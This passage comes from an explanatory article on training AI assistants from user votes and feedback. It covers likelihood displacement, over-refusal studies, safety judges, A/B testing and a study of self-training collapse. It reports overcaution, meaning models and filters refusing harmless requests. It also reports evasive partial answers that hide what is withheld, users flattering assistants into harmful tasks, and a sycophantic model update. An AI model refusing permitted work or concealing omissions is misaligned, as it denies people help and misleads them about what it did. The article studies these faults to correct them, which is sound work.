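The most likely alternative gains the most probability. The last column of the table shows the result of repeating such steps until the bad answer's probability reaches 0.1.

| Response | Before | After, shared in proportion | After many small gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Refusal | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Good answer | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

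When training makes a downvoted answer less likely, both refusals and good answers become more common. A refusal is better than a bad answer if the assistant can't do any better, but a downvote doesn't show whether it could. The assistant may therefore learn to refuse requests it could have answered well. If users also downvote the refusals, later training will make them less common, so this error is most likely where people who have been refused leave without voting.

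### Where the probability really goes

A real language model doesn't have a separate score for each response, so making one response less likely can change the likelihood of others in unexpected ways. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies this in direct preference optimisation, the method that DRIFT uses. The method's loss depends on the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Both can therefore become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further, while some third response becomes more likely. The researchers call this *likelihood displacement*.

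In a simple experiment, training a small model, OLMo-1B, on a single prompt to prefer the answer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. It also raised the probability of other words, including "Yes".

The explanation is geometric. The model represents each word $z$ by a list of numbers $W_z$, and the change in the log-probability of any third word, apart from a term that is the same for all of them, is proportional to

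$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{chosen}} - W_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the first entry stands for agreement and the second for emphasis, with invented values of (1, 0) for "Yes", (−1, 0) for "No" and (−1.5, 1) for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is then (0.5, −1). The agreement entry is positive because "No" is milder than "Never", so "Yes" scores +0.5 in this direction.

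Razin and colleagues found the same effect when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and the researchers marked a refusal as better than an answer. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so another model chose between them. Although the training was meant only to encourage refusals, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose two responses had the least similar internal representations, refusal rates rose.

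A developer may correctly guess that a refusal was downvoted because it was too curt. The obvious remedy is to train the assistant to prefer a kinder refusal. But the two refusals are similar, and training on similar pairs made these models refuse less, so the remedy could make the assistant less safe.

By the same reasoning, penalising a bad answer may also make a good answer to the same question less likely, because the two usually resemble each other more than either resembles a refusal. Later work supports this for GRPO, which scores groups of responses. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that penalising wrong responses can leave correct ones barely more likely than before, or even less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to agents that use tools and finds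 that the effect grows when wrong responses resemble correct ones, and when the model gave the wrong response a low probability to begin with.

Neither of these analyses is about refusals. Razin and colleagues also left open whether KTO, which learns from single votes, has the same problem. It seems safe to say that the 0.54 in the example is only a rough guide and that a developer has to measure refusals after training.

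### From downvoted refusals to compliance

The evidence for the opposite error is more direct. Han and colleagues noticed that Meta's heart model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores, because users seldom react warmly to being refused. They tried to filter such examples out of the training data with a small safety classifier, but this barely reduced the bias. They then left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward to restrain the assistant.

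Safety held fairly well as the weight on hearts increased. On Meta's safety prompts, the baseline assistant gave unsafe responses 11.4% of the time, compared with 12.8% for the version with a moderate weight on hearts and 12.7% for the version with an aggressive weight. Wrongful refusals fell from 14.9% to 13.8% with the moderate weight and 14.6% with the aggressive one. These changes are in the direction one would expect if hearts discourage refusals, but they are small, and tripling the weight did not make them larger, so they may be partly noise.

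Peng and colleagues had much more success correcting the data. When they built WildReward from users' follow-up messages, they noticed that people complained about correct refusals. They had a language model identify these complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of 186,000. They then tested the smaller of their reward models on sensitive requests that should be refused and ordinary requests that should be answered.

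| Training data | Chose the refusal when it was right | Chose the answer when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without correcting complaints about refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without an unrelated step that adds positive examples | 68.3% | 77.5% |

Without the corrections, the reward model nearly always rated answering above refusing for ordinary requests, but it also did so for 71.5% of sensitive ones. The corrections involved only 0.3% of the data. They removed most of the error on sensitive requests, but the model then rated a refusal above a helpful answer for 28% of ordinary ones. Even a step unrelated to refusals moved the first score by 22 points. Peng and colleagues conclude that a reward model's boundary between safe and unsafe is easily disturbed. They then trained an assistant with the reward model, but tested it on mathematics, knowledge, instructions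 and chat, not on safety.

It isn't clear why the correction worked so much better for them than for Meta. One possible reason is that their reviewer was a large model that could read the complaint, whereas Meta used a lightweight classifier on heart reactions. Another is that removing examples of refusals that received no heart doesn't give the reward model any examples of good refusals.

Liu and colleagues found refusals about as common among responses that drew complaints as among others, but the counts were small. In samples of 1,000 responses each, refusals made up about 2.5% in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat. With at most about 25 refusals per sample, a comparison between two samples could easily miss a difference of one percentage point.

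The researchers found a clearer sign of trouble in the positive feedback, which followed requests that were slightly more toxic than random ones in both collections. When they read the examples, they saw that users tended to praise the assistant for not refusing improper requests, and that some used praise to coax it into harmful tasks. A developer who reviewed only negative feedback would miss this.

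Some people who dislike a refusal simply leave, and Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimates how many. Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and answer a nearly identical request from another. Kireyev used this randomness as a natural experiment, comparing how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The comparison covered requests that a moderation tool rated at least slightly risky, because most refusals occur there. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other six.

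If half of all users normally write again, a fall of 17 percentage points would remove about a third of refused users from a sample like Liu and colleagues'. That loss matters, but it is too small to hide a large number of complaints. The method can also give wrong results if a hidden feature of a request, such as a trick for getting around the safety training, affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user writes again.

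Users who continue a conversation aren't necessarily satisfied either. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was positive but very uncertain, and Kireyev attributes it to users who kept retrying the refused request. A developer who counted further messages as approval would have rewarded those refusals.

Users seem to judge refusals more harshly in votes than in follow-up messages. Kireyev cites a study by Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons and ordinary responses won 36%. The study didn't adjust for the kinds of request that get refused, but a reward model trained on those votes would very likely still learn to score refusals lower.

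### Over-refusal in current models

Current assistants refuse some harmless requests, but the measurements mostly point to safety systems as the cause. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models answered nearly every prompt from the older tests of over-refusal.

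Some refusals come from a filter, a separate program that the provider uses to screen conversations. Jordan logged these blocks separately from the models' own refusals and notes that no further message can lift them. If a user downvotes such a block, training the model to be more willing won't help, because the filter will still block the request, and it may make the model less careful with requests that get through. To avoid this, the developer has to log whether the filter or the model refused.

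Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design in May 2026. The prompts came in sets of three that posed the same task for a harmless protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an agent under special legal control. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Some of the prompts were risky, so a high rate is not necessarily over-refusal. The researchers therefore also measured how well each model told the risky prompts from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this, though it ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse at it than earlier versions of Opus, and no better at catching the risky prompts.

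The company behind a model predicted refusals far better than the model's country of origin did. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher through Anthropic's service, and 99.8% of that service's refusals cited safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the service as a whole produces standard refusals, rather than the model judging each case.

Anthropic's reports also distinguish between the model and its filters. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless prompts related to the company's usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, however, the testing company Vals AI recorded refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic says that it reduced the filters' false alarms for the later Fable 5.1, but that they will still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution".

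None of these studies traces over-refusal to user votes, and no other published study appears to do so. A convincing test would be to train two copies of an assistant, one with the votes and one without, and compare how often each refuses harmless requests. Meta's experiment comes closest, and its versions trained on approval refused slightly fewer harmless requests. The shift from bad answers to refusals in the invented example is therefore a plausible danger, but nobody seems to have observed it in a deployed assistant.

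### Judging safety apart from satisfaction

Developers can keep votes from deciding what is safe by giving that decision to a separate judge. How they combine the judge's assessment with the votes matters a great deal. The following example uses invented scores between 0 and 1 for three possible responses to a harmful request.

| Response | Score from votes | Score for safety | Total with weight $w$ on votes |
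|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.9 | 0 | $0.9w$ |
| Safe partial help | 0.6 | 1 | $1 - 0.4w$ |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | $1 - 0.9w$ |

If the assistant can only answer or refuse, the harmful answer wins once the weight $w$ exceeds 0.56. Adding safe partial help as an option raises that threshold to 0.77. A developer could instead discard every unsafe response first and use the votes to choose among the rest. For a harmful request, partial help then wins at any weight. A harmless request still gets a full answer because it has no unsafe responses to discard.

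The second design depends on the judge's accuracy. A judge that reacts to alarming words in a request will discard good answers, much as the filters do.

Meta's arrangement falls between these two designs. Han and colleagues found that the heart and safety rewards tended to conflict, so they applied the safety reward only to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and the heart reward only to prompts from ordinary use. Some ordinary prompts are presumably risky too, and the heart model could still give a low score to a proper refusal of those prompts, which may explain the small rise in unsafe responses.

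*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes judges that a developer could use alongside votes. On harmless prompts, one model scores how helpful the response is, another checks whether it is a refusal, and the reward is the average of the two. Another judge grades the severity of refusals from 1 to 5. Grade 2 includes declining the exact request but offering a useful safe alternative, while grade 5 covers responses that scold the user or refuse even related requests that are safe. This scale would help a developer interpret votes. For example, a downvote on a grade 5 refusal of a harmful request is a reason to move towards grade 2, but not to grade 1, which is full compliance.

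### Partial help in place of a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to imagine a harmless or malicious reason for a request and then rate the response. Partial compliance, which gave general information without details someone could act on, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. But participants liked full compliance best, even when they imagined a malicious reason. The imagined motive had almost no effect on ratings, so votes probably can't help a developer tell malicious users from harmless ones.

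The six reward models in the study undervalued partial compliance, and the nine assistants rarely used it. That may have changed since. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 leading models gave hedged but partly helpful answers to the riskiest prompts. Assistants also seem able to help safely when asked for an explanation instead of usable material, such as instructions. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests this way, keeping the same topics, and the refusals stopped in 263 cases.

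In partial compliance as Zheng and colleagues define it, the assistant is deliberately vague and never says that it is leaving anything out. Some of the popularity of these answers may come from users not noticing that the assistant refused part of the request, just as users don't penalize errors they don't notice. A developer who trained on votes would have no reason to prefer an honest partial answer to an evasive one. It would be better for the assistant to say plainly what it is withholding, even if that brings a few more downvotes.

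In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, where the AI said it was unable to answer, an explanation made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Refusing also did not increase trust in the AI, since participants rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that never refused. An assistant that declines when it should may therefore get no better votes from users for doing so.

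Anthropic has also tried replacing flat refusals with answers from a weaker model. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to early Anthropic data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch. In the rest, a thumbs-down may be a complaint about the switch or about Opus 4.8's answer, and training Fable 5 on it would penalize Fable 5 for an answer it did not write.

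## Checking a diagnosis before training on it

A user who presses thumbs-down after a filter passes their request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 knows whether the switch or the answer annoyed them. The developer can only guess, and the easiest way to test that guess is to ask the user.

### Asking for the reason

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback. The others typically had thumb buttons, often followed by a list of reasons or a text box. Survey research summarised by Pew Research Center shows that people skip questions with fixed options less often than open ones. But *Generative AI feedback*, a guideline from Amazon's Cloudscape design system, warns that users may abandon a form with too many questions.

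Frik and colleagues recommend listing six to eight reasons, followed by "Other" and a text box. They also advise telling users that the details are optional, because users who think they are required may close the form without sending their vote. Google Cloud accepts up to ten reason labels with a thumbs-down.

Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a chatbot on a public website where a thumbs-down opened a list of five reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude, spam, and other. Users of the smaller of two versions chose "off topic" for 47% of their downvotes and "nonsensical or incorrect" for 40%. Paid crowdworkers who sorted that version's bad messages labelled 73% "off topic" and 27% "nonsensical or incorrect". So people who agree that a message is bad may still disagree about the reason.

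In a later, larger sample, 31% of users voted at least once. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers judge each of nearly 16,000 messages from the bot in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*.

| User's reaction | Messages that crowdworkers rated "good" |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
| No vote | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
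| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

The crowdworkers approved of about 49% of the downvoted messages, after weighting by how often users chose each reason. Those downvotes weren't necessarily mistaken, since the crowdworkers weren't in the conversation and may have missed what the user wanted. The reason still matters, because a downvote marked "off topic" is fairly strong evidence of a bad message, while one marked "other" is only slightly stronger evidence than no vote.

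A menu also influences the answers. Frik and colleagues showed a prototype to 13 eBay users. Several found "Not what I was looking for" vague and thought a thumbs-down already expressed it. Staff who reviewed other companies' menus had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". When the text box asked for "any other feedback", some users thought it was only for problems missing from the list. If a menu has no option for bias or offence, users may not realise the company wants to hear about them.

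The order of the reasons may matter too. In *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, which tested a decision aid for patients, people spent 23% of their viewing time on the first item in a list and 13% on the last. *A tale of two test setups* (2019) found that shuffling the options in a physics test spread students' choices more evenly, apparently because some students stopped reading partway through. But most of the earlier studies reviewed in *Effects of Response Option Order on Likert-Type Psychometric Properties and Reactions* found that order had only small effects on rating scales. A list of reasons is more like the physics test than a rating scale. The developer can shuffle the reasons for each user and compare how often people choose a reason when it comes first and when it comes last, much as Joachims and colleagues moved search results to measure the effect of position.

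Language models can write the options, as in Meta's tailored buttons for disliked posts. *FeedAIde* (2026) tested a similar idea for feedback on phone apps, with follow-up questions that depended on what the user was doing. Everyone who tried it preferred it to a plain text field, but the model's first suggestions matched what the user wanted to report only about 30% of the time. A developer who trained on those suggestions without checking them with users would have been wrong in most cases.

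The developer can also use a menu of reasons to test its diagnostic model, by hiding the reasons users gave, having the model guess them, and comparing the two. The result applies only to users who give a reason, and they may differ from those who don't. Suppose 300 of 1,000 downvotes are about refusals, and 60% of those users give a reason, compared with 20% of the rest. Refusals will then make up 180 of the 320 reasons received, or 56%, although they caused only 30% of the downvotes.

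### Changing only the suspected fault

Users can be wrong about the cause, as NVIDIA's engineers found, so a developer may prefer to test the suspected fault directly. Suppose the developer thinks that long introductions cause downvotes on recipes. Telling the assistant to omit the introductions might also change the recipes, so a cleaner test is to let the assistant write as usual and have a program delete the introduction for a random half of users. Any difference in downvotes beyond chance must then come from the deletion.

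GitHub tests its coding assistant on a similar principle. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), the team draws a new random sample of users for each experiment, divides them equally between versions, and changes only the model or software feature being tested. The team chooses its target measures beforehand, so it can't pick whichever one happens to improve.

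These experiments need a lot of data because downvotes are rare. If the downvote rate is $p_1$ in one version and $p_2$ in the other, the number of responses needed in each is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's "power"). For a fall from 1.0% to 0.8%,

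$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.0178}{0.002^2} \approx 35{,}000$$

With that many responses, the developer would expect 350 downvotes in one version and 280 in the other. The difference of 70 is 2.8 times its standard error of 25, and 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84.

| Fall in the downvote rate | Responses needed per version |
|---|---|
| 1.0% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 1.0% to 0.8% | 35,000 |
| 1.0% to 0.9% | 148,000 |
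| 1.0% to 0.98% | 3.8 million |

The paper-reviewing website in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* had 27,587 comments and a downvote rate of 1.0%, but detecting a fall to 0.8% would have required 70,000 comments.

The last row covers an uncommon fault. If only one answer in ten has a long introduction, cutting the rate for those answers from 1.0% to 0.8% lowers the overall rate only to 0.98%, and detecting that change would take millions of answers. The developer can avoid this by counting only answers for which the assistant wrote an introduction. The program deletes the introduction after the assistant writes it, so the developer can identify these answers in both groups. The test then needs about 350,000 answers per version, of which 35,000 count.

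These figures also assume that votes are independent, but some people downvote far more than others. If each user sees 20 responses and the correlation between votes from the same user is 0.05, the requirement grows by a factor of $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$, to about 68,000. GitHub deals with this by calculating most measures per user.

Testing many suspected causes at once also raises the risk of a false positive. With 20 independent measures and no real effects, there is a 64% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level. GitHub doesn't adjust for this, but it interprets each result alongside the stated target, hands-on testing and "guardrail" measures that the change must not harm.

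### When fewer downvotes don't mean better answers

Even if an experiment shows that the change reduced downvotes, the answers may not have improved, because hiding an error or complying with a harmful request can also reduce downvotes.

The change may also affect who votes. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that people who rate Claude's responses are a self-selected group whose conversations may differ from typical ones. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but the users who go on to vote may still differ between groups. If a new version bores people, they may vote less or leave sooner, which would lower the number of downvotes. A fall in thumbs-ups at the same time would be a warning of this. About three quarters of the ratings in that study's late 2024 data were positive, so such a fall should be easy to see.

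*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes an A/B test in which a signal changed without a clear change in the outcome. The test involved 2,674 users of an assistant that can connect people to human staff. In the new version, the share of responses that sent the user to a human fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, and the share that offered to do so fell from 9.56% to 2.49%. The rate at which users reached a human hardly changed, from 8.56% to 8.20%, and the rise in problems that users solved without one was not statistically significant. Someone who counted these responses as failures would therefore have overestimated how many more problems the new version solved. The paper presents the steady rate as a good sign, because it suggests that the assistant wasn't keeping people from help they needed.

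The developer can find out whether answers improved by having reviewers check a random sample from each version without knowing which version produced each answer. Reviewers of factual answers need sources or expertise the user lacked, or they will miss the same errors.

### Declining to learn from unclear reactions

No company can run an experiment for every downvote, and most downvotes come without a reason. The developer can simply leave the unclear ones out. Suppose training on a correct diagnosis brings a benefit $G$, training on a wrong one does harm $H$, and the diagnosis has a chance $p$ of being right. Training is worthwhile only if

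$$pG > (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, if } p > \frac{H}{G+H}$$

If a wrong lesson does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the developer should train only on diagnoses that are at least 75% likely to be right.

Kongsilp's November 2026 study of nightly training shows how much harm a wrong lesson can do. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts to use as lessons, and the model trained on them overnight, along with recent lessons from earlier nights. The model was tested on 50 purchases that it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100 by how well each purchase matched the request. Before any training, it scored about 13.

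The study comprised 127 runs, 115 in the shop and 12 in customer service. The runs differed mainly in the judge they used. One judge had access to the true outcome, which no real system has. Others used the user's stated verdict, interpreted without error, or the model's assessment of its own work, with or without the user's words. The last was a separate model that read the user's reaction and stayed fixed during each run. Kongsilp built three versions of this judge.

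| What chose the lessons | Simulated users | Average score, day 14 | Individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no training) | Plain | 14.2 | All near the starting score |
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | All near 63 |
| The model's own opinion | Plain | 27.0 | All below their day-7 scores |
| Its own opinion, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 0 to 46 |
| The user's stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 | Three at 54–61, two at 14–19 |
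| First reader | Plain | 39.7 | Four at 34–59, one at 6 |
| Second reader | Realistic | 22.5 | Two at 55–57, three at 0–3 |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45.1 | Four at 53–60, one at 0 |

With self-evaluation alone, models improved for about a week and then got worse. In five year-long runs that combined self-evaluation with user feedback, the average final score was 5, compared with 61 in a single year-long run that used the true outcome.

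The plain users said "perfect" only after a fully correct purchase. The realistic ones also gave vague replies, moved on without comment, or gave up politely, and the second reader mistook some of that politeness for success. In one case, a shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The shopper wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second reader gave the attempt the top score with 92% confidence, so the model was trained on it. In three of the five runs, the model trained on one to three of these failed attempts on the first night, its score fell to between 0 and 3 the next day, and it never recovered.

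The third reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. Sarcasm, hedging, silence and thanks for the effort didn't count and were not used to train the model. The reader then classified clear verdicts as good or bad. On 2,622 recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. But it recognized only 59% of plain statements of satisfaction, while the second reader recognized 70%.

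One of the five runs with this reader collapsed after a single misread give-up on the first night. The other four stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks, then declined slowly and scored between 9 and 22 on day 60, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more in the true-outcome runs. The shortage of lessons is an obvious possible cause, but Kongsilp didn't test it by limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day.

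Across 97 of the fourteen-day runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model can only produce failures. The first night is better evidence, since every run started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 0 to 3. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it had never learned anything.

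Even the third reader wasn't enough in the customer-service runs from the first section, which used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and customers who couldn't see the outcome. The reader accepted 444 conversations as lessons, and in 80% of them the model had failed but the customer had thanked it. The larger model's success rate on exam tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Before any training, the reader had approved 30% of failed airline conversations but only 6% of successful ones. Some airline tasks require the assistant to refuse, which may partly explain why customers so rarely thanked it when it succeeded.

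Correct lessons also lowered performance. When the judge knew the true outcome, the larger model's success rate still fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded more often, and it got better at those but worse at retail and telecom. A developer who trains only on clear downvotes could create the same imbalance, because some faults are much easier to confirm than others.

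It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial assistants. The models were tiny, all the users were simulated, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The shopping model mostly learned to finish a purchase, so a collapse meant that it had stopped buying. Kongsilp also wrote the realistic users' behaviour and built the third reader after seeing the second one fail. The examples in the third reader's labelling guide included a near copy of one misread give-up. A large assistant that trains on millions of votes would probably not collapse because of one bad lesson. Still, Kongsilp's advice to trust a verdict only when the user can check the result seems sound. That would mean trusting users on whether a joke is funny, but usually not on whether a drug dose is right.

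A developer can also exclude feedback from particular users. *BlenderBot 3* summarises an experiment in which half of the simulated users were trolls. Removing suspicious users and examples cut the trained model's error rate from 31% to 12%, and raised it only from 4% to 5% when there were no trolls. The gain was smaller on real votes, where Xu and colleagues raised their reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0% by discarding votes from users who often disagreed with a model's predictions. Training on about 23,000 crowdworker labels instead of 94,000 votes raised accuracy to 88.8%, although crowdworkers had also labelled the test set. Such filtering can also remove sincere users with unusual tastes.

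### Limiting the damage

Some wrong diagnoses will pass all of these tests. Giving votes a low weight, such as the 0.1 that Meta gave hearts in its moderate version, limits how much misread votes can change the assistant.

Separate measures of truth and safety can catch problems that votes miss or encourage. Liu and colleagues found, for example, that some users praise an assistant to get harmful answers. Xu and colleagues trained a chatbot using a reward model based partly on votes. Its quality score, the share of responses that the reward model rated good, rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but in the most hostile conversations the share of safe responses fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. They then taught the chatbot a stock reply that changed the subject, which made it safe 99.4% of the time, but it used the reply so often that its quality score fell to 39.7%. Measuring only quality or only safety would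 have missed one of these problems. Varying the reply and adding examples of safe conversations where it was out of place brought quality back to 90.4% and kept safety at 99.6%.

Some outcomes become visible only later. Kongsilp suggests watching for returned purchases and cancelled bookings, because people don't return purchases out of politeness. For a coding assistant, the developer could check whether the user kept the code a week later. These outcomes take time to appear and have other causes as well, but they can reflect facts the user didn't know when voting.

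The developer can also test for known spurious lessons. To check for Meta's goodbyes, it can generate responses to the same prompts with the old and new versions and count how many contain "bye". By the formula above, detecting a rise from 0.72% to 2.8%, as in Meta's aggressive version, takes only about 600 responses per version and no users. It can similarly compare answers to a factual question with and without a user's mistaken opinion, or count refusals of harmless requests. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chat models built to be engaging, reports an A/B test for every model update. It also reports tracking emojis, positive sentiment, preachy tone, repeated templates and violations of users' instructions.

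Such tests matter only if a bad result can stop a release. According to OpenAI, its reviews in early 2025 included automated tests, hands-on testing by experts, safety tests and a small A/B test. The safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, it said it would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some models, a trial with volunteers who would give direct feedback.

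An experiment that isolates one suspected fault can identify a cause. The developer still has to test the finished model, because changes can interact, as OpenAI believes they did in that update. The developer also needs people to talk to the model, because nobody would think to measure a behavior such as goodbyes until someone had noticed it.
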